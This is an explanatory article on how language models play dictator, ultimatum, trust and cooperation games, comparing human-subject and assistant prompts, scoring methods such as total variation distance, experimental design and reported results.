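# Simulating a human participant or choosing as the assistant: how the role in the prompt changes language models' play in economic games

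## What are the games, and in what ways is a model asked to play them?

Economic games are short experiments in which people divide or exchange money under fixed rules. Economists and psychologists use them to measure generosity, fairness and trust, usually with anonymous players and real payments. Since 2022, researchers have also run these games with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some want to know whether a model can stand in for human subjects, which would make experiments far cheaper. Others want to know how an AI system behaves when it makes its own decisions about money. Both groups can use the same rules and sums, but their prompts, the text they give the model, differ in who the player is supposed to be.

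### The games and how people play them

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, receives a sum of money, say $100, and decides how much of it to give to a second player, a stranger who has no say. The giving rate is the share given away, so a dictator who gives $30 has a giving rate of 30%. Standard economic theory predicts a giving rate of zero because it assumes players care only about their own money.

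Most people give something in the dictator game. The usual benchmark is *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011), a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier studies) of 129 experiments. About 36% of dictators gave nothing, 17% gave half and 5% gave everything, and the mean was about 28%. *Can Machines Think Like Humans?* (Ma, 2024), a study of language models in the same game, takes its human benchmark from this meta-analysis. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the 28% mean. *Aging and wisdom* (Lim and Yu, 2015) quotes a higher average, 42.64%, which covers only the 64% of dictators who gave something. Including the others as zeros lowers it to about 27%, close to the overall mean of 28%.

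One limit of Engel's benchmark is that nearly 95% of the dictators were students, according to Lim and Yu. Zhang and Ortmann re-analysed Engel's data in 2014 and found the results robust with one exception. The original analysis had missed that dictators give less when the rules also let them take money from the other player.

Dictators gave more in a much larger sample of ordinary adults. Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024), in *The determinants of trust*, analysed the choices of 7,236 people in samples representative of Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the UK and the USA. These dictators gave 43% on average. Only 9% gave nothing, 51% gave exactly half and 8% gave everything. Age probably explains part of the gap, since Engel found that refusals to give become rarer as people get older. The order of play may also explain part of it, because the participants had already played two games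 about trust and cooperation. A model that gives 45% therefore looks far too generous compared with Engel's dictators but quite ordinary compared with those of Kovacs and colleagues.

The ultimatum game adds a veto. A proposer with $100 offers a responder part of it, say $40. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps $60 and the responder gets $40; if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would take any offer above zero, and a proposer who knew this would offer a cent. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offer 40% on average and that responders turn down 16% of offers. Refusing costs the responder money, so a refusal is usually read as a punishment for unfairness. The risk of refusal also gives even a selfish proposer a reason to offer a decent share, which plausibly explains why proposers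 give more than Engel's dictators do.

In the trust game, an investor with $100 can send some of it, say $50, to a trustee. The experimenter triples the transfer, so the trustee now holds $150 and can return any part of it or none. A selfish trustee returns nothing, and an investor who expects that sends nothing. But Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, collected 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants and found that investors sent 50% of their money on average and trustees returned 37% of what they had available. In the example, the trustee would return $55.50 and keep $94.50, and the investor would finish with $105.50, only $5.50 more than at the start. In many versions the trustee also starts with some money, so the return rate is a share of a larger amount. Kovacs and colleagues used such a version, and their investors sent 60% and their trustees returned 34%.

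### How a language model arrives at a number

A language model computes probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), given all the text so far. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The resulting text is called the completion. Because the draws are random, the same model can answer $50 in one run of a dictator game and $30 in the next. Researchers therefore run a prompt many times and look at the spread of answers, much as they would with many people.

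A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If the model assigns an answer *i* the probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, then at temperature *T* the program draws it with a probability proportional to *p<sub>i</sub>*<sup>1/*T*</sup>. At *T* = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and as *T* approaches zero the probability of drawing the most likely answer approaches 100%. For example, if a model assigns 70% to "$50", 20% to "$30" and 10% to "$0", and each answer is a single token, the average gift at temperature 1 is $41. At 0.5 the probabilities become roughly 91%, 7% and 2%, and the average rises to almost $48. A narrow spread of gifts can therefore partly reflect the temperature, which can also change the average. Ma drew a temperature between 0 and 1 at random for every trial and found that higher temperatures went with larger gifts in Llama models and smaller ones in GPT-4o. That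 would fit the arithmetic, since the direction of the change depends on which answer was most likely at temperature 1.

The probabilities come from two stages of training. In the first, developers train a network to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. The resulting base model has no fixed character. It will continue a court transcript as a court transcript and a love letter as a love letter. In the second stage, post-training, developers use example dialogues and feedback from people who judge the answers to turn the base model into an assistant that follows instructions and has its own typical manner and values. This matters for the games because the "you" in "What would you do?" clearly refers to someone only after post-training. A base model may continue the question with another question, as if it were halfway through a questionnaire.

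Chat systems also accept a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's message. Companies use it to set tone and rules. A researcher can use it to say who the player is, or can include that in the user's message with the game.

### The first simulated subjects

Researchers began casting models as human subjects in 2022 and 2023, using models that are now obsolete. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) proposed testing whether a model can reproduce the behaviour of a whole sample of people, rather than pass for one person as in the Turing test. They presented the ultimatum game as a story in which Mr. Wagner has $10 and offers Ms. Huang $4. The text breaks off after "Ms. Huang decides to", and the researchers compared the probabilities of "accept" and "reject" as the next word. They repeated this for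 every whole-dollar offer and for 10,000 pairs of names, chosen to vary in gender and ethnic background.

With OpenAI's text-davinci-002, acceptance rates came close to human ones. The simulated responders rarely accepted $0 or $1 and almost always accepted $5 or more. With smaller models, the size of the offer made no difference. There is reason for some caution about the close match, because the ultimatum game is famous and its results appear widely in the training text. Aher and colleagues guarded against this problem in their other three experiments by writing new variants, but they did not do so for the ultimatum game. The names also had a surprisingly large effect. Simulated men accepted $2 from a woman about 60% of the time, while simulated women accepted $2 from a man about 20% of the time. Experiments with people show no such uniform pattern.

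In another experiment, Aher and colleagues asked simulated participants to estimate obscure quantities, such as the melting point of aluminium. With newer models, most of the simulated participants gave the exact answer. The researchers called this the hyper-accuracy distortion and suspected that post-training caused it by rewarding true answers, even though a realistic human subject is often wrong.

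*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) supplied the argument for the method. Economists have long reasoned about *Homo economicus*, an imaginary person who maximises gain, and the paper proposes a language model, *Homo silicus*, as a companion. The model's training text includes most of published social science and countless examples of people bargaining, shopping and complaining about prices, so the paper treats the trained model as an implicit computational model of humans. The researcher gives it money, preferences and a situation and observes what it does. The paper stresses that the results are closer to theory than to evidence, because they suggest what people might do but have to be confirmed with human participants.

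The paper's revised version of February 2026 includes dictator games in which the dictator picks one of two fixed divisions. In one game, the dictator can give both players 400, or give the other player 750 and keep 375. The equal division was chosen by 52% of human subjects. Horton and colleagues put six such games to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3-70B and a DeepSeek model, 100 times each. Without further instructions, the models' choices differed clearly from those of people. Llama leaned towards its own payoff, and the other three leaned towards the larger total. When an instruction said that the player cared only about fairness, or only about its own payoff, the models nearly always chose accordingly.

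Horton and colleagues then searched for the mixture of such single-minded players that best matched the human data. For GPT-4o it was 53% selfish, 37% concerned with the total and 10% concerned with fairness. On a second set of games, not used in the fitting, the mixtures roughly halved the average squared error across the four models, from 0.182 to 0.094. However, this improvement came from fitting the mixtures to human choices, not from the bare models.

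### One game, four prompts

The same dictator game can reach a model in four forms, which differ only in who holds the money and who is speaking:

| Kind of prompt | Wording |
|---|---|
| Human-subject prompt | You are a human participant in an economics experiment. You have $100 to divide between yourself and another player, a stranger who must accept your decision. How much do you give? |
| Assistant prompt | You are an AI system. Answer as yourself and do not play a human. You have $100 to divide between yourself and another player, a stranger who must accept your decision. How much do you give? |
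| Unspecified role | You have $100 to divide between yourself and another player, a stranger who must accept your decision. How much do you give? |
| Advisor prompt | A player has $100 to divide between herself and another player, a stranger who must accept her decision. How much should she give? |

The human-subject prompt is a factual question about how people play, put in the form of a role. The role can be a single phrase, as in the table, or a persona, which is a described person with traits such as age, job and income. Ma assembled each persona at random from nine demographic traits and one of sixteen personality types. Ma also ran a variant in which the model predicted what the described person would do instead of playing that person. Aher and colleagues' unfinished story about Ms. Huang falls somewhere between playing and predicting. Because researchers know how people play, they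 can check the model's responses to all of these versions, over many runs, against human data.

The assistant prompt is used to find out what the AI system itself would do. Human data can still serve as a comparison, but they cannot show that the answer is wrong. A model also gives up less than a student in a laboratory would by giving all its money away. Kovacs and colleagues paid their participants for one randomly drawn game, so generosity could cost them real money, whereas a model's $100 exists only in the text, and an AI system has no obvious use for it anyway.

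With the advisor prompt, the researcher asks the model to judge what is right or sensible. People can say that half would be fair and then keep $80, so a gap between a model's advice and its choice under another prompt is not in itself a contradiction. But because the two can differ, a researcher cannot infer one from the other.

The remaining kind of prompt leaves the role unspecified. It is common in published work and the hardest to interpret. After post-training, "you" normally means the assistant, but the text of the game looks just like the instructions given to human subjects, and the training data contain many such instructions along with reports of what the subjects did. Small details can favor one reading over the other. In the games that Horton and colleagues used, for example, the players are called "Person A" and "Person B", which suggests humans without saying so. Even an instruction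 such as "You only care about your own payoff" gives the player a motive without specifying whether the player is a person or a machine.

Zhang and colleagues used a neutral prompt of this kind as their baseline. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, gave 46.4% on average. It gave 49.1% when told to be generous and 22.1% when told to be selfish. The researchers treat the amount given as a measure of the model's altruism. Horton and colleagues similarly call Llama-3-70B "seemingly more selfish" based on choices it made without a persona. Either description may be apt, but 46.4% could equally be a guess at what an experimental subject would do, or a view of what a fair person ought to do, and the number would look the same in each case. Calling such answers the model's own is the researcher's interpretation, and whether any choice in these games is the model's own is a separate question.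 A simple first check is to run the same game again with the role spelled out and see whether the answers change.

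## How should the two prompts be compared and scored?

Running the same game with a human-subject prompt and an assistant prompt produces two sets of answers. Researchers need a score to tell whether the two sets differ and whether either resembles human answers. They usually use the average gift, which is easy to report but doesn't show how gifts vary within a group.

### Why matching the human average is not enough

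The dictators in Engel's data gave 28% on average, but 36.1% of them gave nothing, 16.7% gave half, 5.4% gave everything and 41.7% gave some other amount. A model that gives $28 out of $100 every time would therefore match the human mean almost exactly while behaving like hardly any of the dictators.

Something close to this happens with real models. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested whether the averages of twelve open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) fell within a fixed margin of human averages. Only Qwen2.5-14B passed in the ultimatum game, with an average offer of 40%, the same as the human average. But its averages across batches of 50 games had a standard deviation of 0.00, so nearly all its offers were probably the same.

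Total variation distance compares whole distributions instead. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of people in group *i* and *q<sub>i</sub>* is the model's share, the distance is

½ × Σ |*p<sub>i</sub>* − *q<sub>i</sub>*|

The distance is the share of the model's answers that would have to move to another group to match the human shares. It runs from 0% for identical distributions to 100% for distributions with nothing in common. For example, if a hypothetical model gives nothing in half of its runs and half the money in the rest, its shares differ from the human ones by 13.9, 33.3, 5.4 and 41.7 points. These differences add up to 94.3, and half of that is a distance of 47%.

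| Invented model | Average gift | Distance from Engel's dictators |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives half | 50% | 83% |
| Gives nothing or half, equally often | 25% | 47% |
| Always gives 28% | 28% | 58% |

The model with the best average does not have the best distribution. Even 58% understates the mismatch, because the group "any other amount" includes both a gift of $5 and one of $45, and the constant $28 counts as a match for every gift in the group. With a separate group for every whole dollar, the distance would be close to 100%, since few people give exactly $28. Distances from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same groups, and a researcher should fix the groups before seeing the data.

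Total variation distance also does not account for how far apart two amounts are. If gifts are grouped by whole dollar, a gift of $49 counts as just as different from $50 as a gift of $0. The Wasserstein distance, which Bin Tareaf used for a game about choosing numbers, measures how far the model's answers would have to move on average to match people's. Engel's mean implies that the people in the "other" group gave about 34% on average. If all of them gave exactly that, the three invented models would be about 27, 12 and 20 percentage points away from people, in the order of the table. This ranking is the same as under total variation distance, but the two measures can rank models differently.

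Neither distance would be zero even for a sample of real people. Thirty dictators drawn at random from Engel's data would miss the full distribution by about 11% on average by chance, and a hundred would miss it by about 6%. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes a measure called completeness that accounts for this. It measures how much of the gap between a naive guess and the best achievable score a model closes. If "always half" is the naive guess and 6% is the best achievable score, the model that always gives 28% closes about a third of the gap.

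### A Turing test that favours uniform answers

The best-known score for models in these games works differently. It comes from *A Turing Test* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2023), later published as *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans* (2024). Early versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, labeled ChatGPT-3 and ChatGPT-4 in the paper, played six games. The dictator game prompt did not specify a role, although the system prompt told the model it was a helpful assistant. Each model played each game role 30 times. The human data came from a classroom platform with 88,595 players, mostly college and high school students.

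The test draws one choice at random from the chatbot and one from the human data, then compares how common the two are among humans. The chatbot wins if its choice is more common, loses if it is less common and ties if the two are equally common. Mei and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times per game and compared the results with those of a random human in the chatbot's place.

In the dictator game, ChatGPT-4 always gave $50, while people gave $25.68 on average. It won 45.6% of the comparisons, tied 20.6% and lost 33.9%. A random human won 39.7% and lost 39.5%, so ChatGPT-4 scored as more human than a random human did. ChatGPT-3 varied its gifts and gave $35.17 on average, which is closer to the human mean, but it lost 75.4% of its comparisons.

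The arithmetic explains this odd result. The test scores a response by its probability among human responses. Let *p<sub>i</sub>* now be the share of people who give the amount *i*. A random human gives amount *i* with probability *p<sub>i</sub>* and then scores *p<sub>i</sub>*, so the average human score is Σ*p<sub>i</sub>*². A machine that always gives the commonest amount scores the largest share, *p*<sub>max</sub>, every time. Because no *p<sub>i</sub>* is larger than *p*<sub>max</sub>,

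Σ*p<sub>i</sub>*² ≤ *p*<sub>max</sub> × Σ*p<sub>i</sub>* = *p*<sub>max</sub>

The machine therefore does at least as well as a random human, and does better unless all the amounts people give are equally common.

The most common gift in the classroom data was almost certainly $0, not $50. ChatGPT-4's losses show that 33.9% of people chose an amount more common than $50, which had a share of about 20.6%. Two such amounts would add up to more than 41%, so there was only one. A program that always kept all the money would then have won about 66% of its comparisons, tied the rest and lost none, so no player could look more human by this test.

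Mei and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a chatbot that always plays the most common human action can only win or tie, and add that a judge who knew the chatbot's habits would catch it. Total variation distance measures how well such a judge would do. If a single choice is equally likely to come from the model or from a person, the best possible judge identifies the source with probability ½ × (1 + distance). If 20.6% of people give $50, a model that always gives $50 has a distance of 79.4%, and the judge is right about 90% of the time. The original test answers the narrower question of whether a single choice could plausibly have come from a person, as a $50 gift plainly could.

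A rerun with newer models shows the same bias towards uniformity. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B play four of the games 100 times each. GPT-4o gave $50 in every dictator game and passed the test in all the games. Llama failed in two, more than any other model. Yet the average standard deviation of Llama's choices, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.218, close to the human 0.231, while GPT-4o's was 0.054. Llama may well have spread its choices over the wrong amounts. Still, because a constant answer can pass so easily, it is hard to accept Wang and colleagues' reading that passing shows that the more advanced models are more human-like.

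The problem may get worse, because models become more deterministic as they become more capable, according to the literature review in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026).

### One person or a population?

Most people in the classroom data made one choice per game, so the variation in human choices is largely variation between people, while ChatGPT-4's thirty answers all come from one system. Mei and colleagues point this out and conclude that the difference between the two distributions is not informative, since one person asked thirty times might be just as consistent.

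A model's answers vary between runs because its tokens are drawn at random. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that this draw is mathematically the same as adding random noise, scaled by the temperature, to the model's internal score for each option and taking the highest total. When a model answers at once, an identical prompt produces the same scores in every run, and only the noise changes. When it reasons first, the reasoning also varies between runs, but this comes from the same kind of noise and doesn't correspond to differences in taste between people.

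Statisticians separate the two kinds of variation by splitting the total variance:

total variance = average variance within a person + variance between people's averages

Suppose a researcher gives a model 100 personas. In one outcome, every persona gives $0 or $50 at random. In another, half the personas always give $0 and the other half always give $50. Both outcomes have the same average and the same 47% distance from Engel's dictators, but only in the second do the personas differ from one another. The researcher can distinguish the two outcomes only by running each persona several times.

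When researchers do repeat personas, they often find very little variation within them. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) gave GPT-4o 100 combinations of a persona and an opinion survey question, 50 times each. In 57% of the combinations, all 50 answers were the same. This would do no harm if the personas differed from one another as much as people do, but they did not. The total variation distance between the answers pooled over 100 personas and the human survey results was 46%. It was only 22% when the same model was asked to describe the distribution of human answers in a single reply.

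A model may therefore have information about how people vary but still give a narrow spread of answers under a human-subject prompt, because it fails to turn that information into separate answers. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested this by telling models to choose one of two letters with a stated probability, such as one in four. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the more likely letter every time, and GPT-6 Luna did so in 954 of 960 replies. When Haiku had access to a random-number tool, its average error fell from 16.8 to 2.1 percentage points. A model that could state Engel's figures correctly might still never give $0 when asked to play one dictator at a time.

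Rewording can also lead to the opposite mistake by creating a spread that looks like human variety. In one of Foster's games, both options were equally good, and Gemma 4 31B, playing one of the two roles, picked whichever option came first in all 1,440 replies. Foster had put each option first equally often, so the pooled result was exactly 50–50. Anyone who saw only the total might have concluded the model was mixing its choices.

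The prompt determines whether a model stands for one person or a population. An assistant prompt addresses one system, so its answers can reasonably all be alike. A set of personas is meant to represent a population, so its answers should be distributed like those of humans. The bare phrase "you are a human participant" leaves unclear whether the model should play a randomly chosen person or a typical one. Wang and colleagues suggest treating a model without a persona as a representative individual, but "representative" could mean giving $28, the average gift, or $0, the most common one.

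For the assistant prompt, the useful results are the giving rate and its stability across rewordings, with human data only as background. Uniformity still matters, because a model that always gives half may make that choice for millions of users, far more people than one person with the same habit would affect.

The effect of the role is the difference between the same model's answers under the two prompts, so measuring it requires no human data. The difference is measured in both the giving rate and total variation distance. Total variation distance is useful because it captures changes that leave the average the same, such as a switch from always giving $25 to giving $0 half the time and $50 the other half.

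### A clean experiment

A clean test would cross the four roles (human subject, assistant, unspecified and advisor) with three recipients (another human, an AI and the user), making twelve conditions.

The recipient has to vary separately from the role because changing the role can also change which recipient the prompt implies. "Another player" probably means a human when the model plays a human participant, but it could mean a second AI when the model answers as itself. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people made choices that lowered payoffs in all five games when their partner was an AI instead of a human. If an assistant prompt yields larger gifts, the cause could be the model's role or the recipient, and only the crossed design can separate the two. The main comparison should use the eight cells with a human or an AI recipient, and not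 those where the recipient is the user, because a simulated human would not normally know that there is a user.

The prompts should also differ only in the role, but the simple versions of the four prompts differ slightly in other ways. The advisor prompt asks what a player *should* give, while the other three ask what the player *does* give. Adding an advisor prompt that asks what the player *will* give would separate the effect of changing the speaker from the effect of changing the verb. The assistant prompt is also longer and more emphatic because it includes an instruction not to play a human, so the human-subject prompt needs an equally firm instruction to stay in its role.

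Small details of the set-up can easily have a larger effect than the role. In Bin Tareaf's version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or exploit the other, reversing the order of the two actions lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. An instruction to reason step by step lowered Qwen3-8B's rate by 99 points. When Wang and colleagues replaced a free choice of amount with a list of 21 options, results changed significantly in 55% of their combinations of model and game role. The answer format, temperature, reasoning setting and position of the role instruction should therefore be the same in all twelve cells.

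Every cell also needs the same set of paraphrases. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), for example, uses several equivalent wordings of the dictator game and pots from $5 to $15. Other useful changes are to ask how much the player keeps instead of gives, and to mention the recipient before the dictator. The researcher can then compare roles within each paraphrase, which cancels out any wording effect that is the same under both roles.

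The next step is to check whether the model understands the payoffs. In a trust game with human players, *The role of future planning, patience, and risk tolerance for prospective reciprocity* required participants to answer two of three comprehension questions correctly before they played. A model could answer similar questions, such as how much each player ends up with after a gift of $30. Asking them in a separate conversation is safer, because the questions might change the model's choice.

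Correct answers do not show that the model uses the payoffs when it chooses. Bin Tareaf tested this by changing the ultimatum game so that a responder who refused an offer received 40 points. Qwen3-8B still accepted every offer, even offers of 10. Only one of the twelve models, a version of DeepSeek's R1 trained to reason, set its minimum acceptable offer at the level the new rule made profitable. In a dictator game, a researcher could have the recipient receive only ten cents of each dollar given. No choice would be wrong, but if a model still gave $50, there would be reason to suspect that it was ignoring the change in payoffs.

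The results for each role should also include the share of refusals. An assistant prompt is more likely than a human-subject prompt to produce replies such as "I am an AI and cannot own money", and dropping these replies could leave two sets of answers that are no longer comparable. In the dictator, ultimatum and trust games of Mei and colleagues, 12.67% of ChatGPT-3's answers were invalid, compared with 1.33% of ChatGPT-4's.

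### How many runs does it take?

Suppose a model gives exactly half in 50% of runs under one role and in 60% under another. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The number of independent runs needed in each cell is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With *p*₁ = 0.5 and *p*₂ = 0.6, this comes to 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385. With the 30 runs that Mei and colleagues used, only differences of roughly 35 percentage points or more would be detectable this reliably.

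Detecting a ten-point difference in the average giving rate usually takes fewer runs. The number needed per cell is 2 × 7.84 × *σ*² / 10², where *σ* is the standard deviation of the gifts in percentage points. If the gifts vary about as much as people's do, with a standard deviation of 30 points, this is roughly 140 runs. ChatGPT-3's gifts had a standard deviation of about 13.5 points, which would require 29. Since averages can hide changes in the distribution, 385 is the better figure to plan with.

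Both calculations assume that every run adds new information, but repeated runs of the same prompt often add little. In the games where one option had a higher prize, Foster found that Gemma 4 31B made the same choice in all 40 runs for 65 of 72 versions of the prompt. Foster therefore used 12 variants of every prompt and calculated the uncertainty from the differences between variants. Running a single wording 1,000 times gives a precise result for that wording but very little information about the effect of the role.

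If *K* paraphrases appear under both roles, with *m* runs of each, the requirement for a ten-point difference is roughly

*K* = 7.84 × [*τ*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *m*] / 0.1²

where *τ* is the standard deviation of the role effect from one paraphrase to another. If it is 10 points, *p* is about one half and *m* is 40, the formula gives 18 paraphrases, or about 20 after a correction for small samples. That means 800 runs per cell and 9,600 for all twelve cells, which is feasible because each run is only a short exchange. If the role effect varies by 20 points between paraphrases, the number rises to about 43 paraphrases. A pilot study would show which case applies.

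To show that the role makes no difference, the researcher needs an equivalence test, because a non-significant result is not enough. In Bin Tareaf's test, the whole 90% confidence interval has to lie inside a margin chosen beforehand, which was 5 percentage points for dictator giving. The researcher should also name the main comparison in advance, because twelve cells make 66 possible pairs and a few would probably differ by chance. The natural choice is to compare the human-subject and assistant prompts with a human recipient.

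### What would each explanation predict?

There are several possible reasons why a role might change a model's choices. They lead to different patterns in the crossed design:

| Possible explanation | What the experiment should show |
|---|---|
| The model simulates whoever the prompt describes | Human-subject answers vary between personas as people do, and they shift as people's choices do when the payoffs change |
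| Habits from post-training carry over into every role | Human-subject answers stay close to the assistant's choices and the advisor's recommendations, while the base model's answers are closer to people's |
| Money has no value to an AI | The assistant gives more to humans than a simulated human does, but has no such reason to give to another AI; the gap shrinks if the prompt gives the AI a use for the money |
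| The assistant's training favours the user | The assistant gives most when the user is the recipient |
| The model repeats published results | Human-subject answers match people in the standard game but not when the story or payoffs are new |
| The wording causes the difference | The role effect changes size or direction from one paraphrase to the next |

More than one of these explanations may be true at once, and some are hard to tell apart in a single cell. If the assistant is generous to a human recipient, the cause could be a habit from post-training or that money has no value to an AI. Testing an AI recipient helps separate the two, because a general habit of sharing equally should apply there too, whereas if money is useless to the assistant, it is presumably useless to the other AI, and the assistant has no reason to share it.

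*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) finds that base models predict human decisions in games better than their post-trained versions do, which fits the idea of habits that carry over. But post-training also narrows the spread of answers even when no values are involved. Jang and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B to draw from simple stated distributions, such as a fair coin. The base model's answers differed from those distributions by an average total variation distance of 20%, and the post-trained version's by 54%. So if a post-trained model gives half in every run as a "human participant", the cause could be a habit of fairness or an inability to vary its answers. Asking the same model to describe how 100 participants would divide the money helps to separate the two. A description close to Engel's four groups would point to the inability to vary, while one in which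 nearly everyone gives half would mean that the model overestimates people's generosity.

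## What do models choose when the prompt gives them no human role?

Researchers often describe AI assistants as more generous than people, an idea that goes back to models that are now obsolete. In *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more in a repeated prisoner's dilemma than people do in published studies. The version of GPT-4 that Mei and colleagues tested also cooperated more than the median person in that game. In the trust game it avoided sending nothing, a choice many people make.

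Most of the evidence comes from prompts that don't specify a role. Some researchers add the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", which suggests that "you" means the AI, but they rarely tell the model explicitly to answer as an AI system. The results therefore show what models do when they aren't asked to be human, which is only indirect evidence of what they do when asked to answer as themselves.

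### An even split in most wordings

*Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) ran the dictator game with eight models: DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3 Haiku, Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x7B. The standard version gave the model $10 and told it to "decide how to distribute them between you and a participant". The researchers wrote ten neutral wordings by hand and ran each one ten times at temperature 1, giving up to 100 answers per model in each condition. Each model answered in its own words, then converted its answers into amounts or marked them as refusals. The results exclude refusals and unusable answers.

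Most models typically split the money evenly, whatever the system prompt, the amount or the unit. When models didn't split it evenly, they usually gave more than half, and Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of the money. Only Qwen tended to keep more than half. Einwiller and colleagues compare this with the human dictators in Engel's study, who kept more than two thirds on average.

The result for Llama-3-70B is odd because Horton and colleagues called this model "seemingly more selfish". In their games, the dictator had to pick one of two fixed divisions, while Einwiller and colleagues let the model divide the money freely. A label such as "selfish" or "generous" may therefore fit a model in one answer format but not in another.

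Einwiller and colleagues also tried eight system prompts. One was empty, three were short phrases such as "You are an assistant", and four came from real products: DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini. The short phrases changed little, except in Mixtral. DeepSeek's long system prompt made several models markedly more generous, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini, and Grok's prompt had a similar effect. Claude's prompt had no significant effect, so the increase more likely came from something specific in the DeepSeek and Grok prompts than from a fuller description of an assistant. The paper inconsistently lists Llama both among the models that shifted and among those that did not.

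DeepSeek and Claude gave close to half in nearly all conditions, including when they divided litres of water or kilograms of rice. Gemini's giving varied far more. It gave much more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", although the two mean the same thing. It also gave a larger share of larger amounts, whereas people give a smaller share as the amount grows. An average over all these conditions would describe Gemini's behaviour poorly, because small changes in wording affected its answers so much.

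Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, likewise found that most models favour equal splits in dictator-style games. Whether an equal split is generous depends on which people the models are compared with.

### More generous than which people?

A model that gives half looks generous compared with Engel's dictators, but it is close to the 43% average for adults in the study by Kovacs and colleagues.

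Some human benchmarks are much lower. Российская газета's *Нейросети значительно охотнее человека готовы помочь с финансами* (2026), a Russian newspaper article on dictator games run by researchers at the Higher School of Economics in Perm, puts the usual human gift at 28–30%. It reports that the models gave 41–68% more than people and, when the rules let them take money from the other player, did so 29% less often. If the comparison is with the usual human gift, the models gave roughly 40–50% of the money, which is close to what Einwiller and colleagues saw. But the article names neither the models nor the prompts, so its figures cannot show how an assistant behaves when it has no human role.

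A paper from the same group gives these details. In *Гендерные различия в игре диктатора* ("Gender differences in the dictator game"), Parshakov, Paklina and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 decisions about how to split $10 from GPT-5, Grok-4, YandexGPT 5 Pro, GigaChat 2 Max and Qwen3-235B. "Male" players gave $3.57 on average and "female" players $4.18. In the human experiment they used for comparison, men gave $0.82 and women $1.60. The models gave 4.4 times as much as people in the male role and 2.6 times as much in the female role. This gap is far bigger than the newspaper's 41–68%, which must come from a different comparison.

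The models in this paper played twenty participant profiles, so they had a human role and the result doesn't test the claim about assistants. It does show how much the human benchmark matters. The models gave 36–42% of the money, less than the people in the study by Kovacs and colleagues gave. They look extraordinarily generous only because the human dictators in this comparison gave 8% and 16%.

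The claim also fails for some models when the human benchmark stays the same. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, compared ten models with people, using the design of an earlier high-stakes experiment. Four models were consistently more generous than people and two consistently less. Only five of the ten offered more in the ultimatum game, where the other player can refuse, than in the dictator game. This suggests that the other five models' ultimatum offers were not strategic.

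### Cooperation without a persona

In the dictator game, giving always costs the giver money. When both players choose, cooperating can be profitable, so it is weaker evidence of generosity. In *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) used such games to compare models with both people and economic theory.

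Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 10 points, and if both defect, each earns 5. If only one cooperates, the cooperator earns *S* points and the defector earns *T*. The researchers varied *S* from 0 to 10 and *T* from 5 to 15, which gives 121 games. With *S* = 0 and *T* = 15, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting pays more whatever the other player does. With *S* = 8 and *T* = 7, cooperating always pays more. The human data came from more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona in 2014.

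Cera Palatsi and colleagues gave the models the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and no persona. They labelled the options A and B, referred to the "other player", and promised 10 euros per point. Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B played every game 20 times. The researchers compared the models' cooperation rates with those of people and with the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. The gaps in the table are the square roots of the paper's average squared differences, so they show roughly how far apart two cooperation rates were in a typical game.

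| Player | Average cooperation | Gap from people | Gap from the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48% | – | 31 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 18 points | 30 points |
| Mistral-7B | 72% | 30 points | 43 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57% | 25 points | 19 points |

Llama's choices predicted human cooperation better than the equilibrium did, though Llama cooperated less than people on average. Part of its 18-point gap is due to chance, since using only 20 runs would by itself produce a gap of up to 11 points. Qwen came closest to the equilibrium but still cooperated more than people. This is possible because the 121 games include 25 prisoner's dilemmas and 25 games in which cooperating is always more profitable. A player who cares only about points will cooperate in those 25 profitable cases, so cooperating more than people overall is not by itself a sign of generosity.

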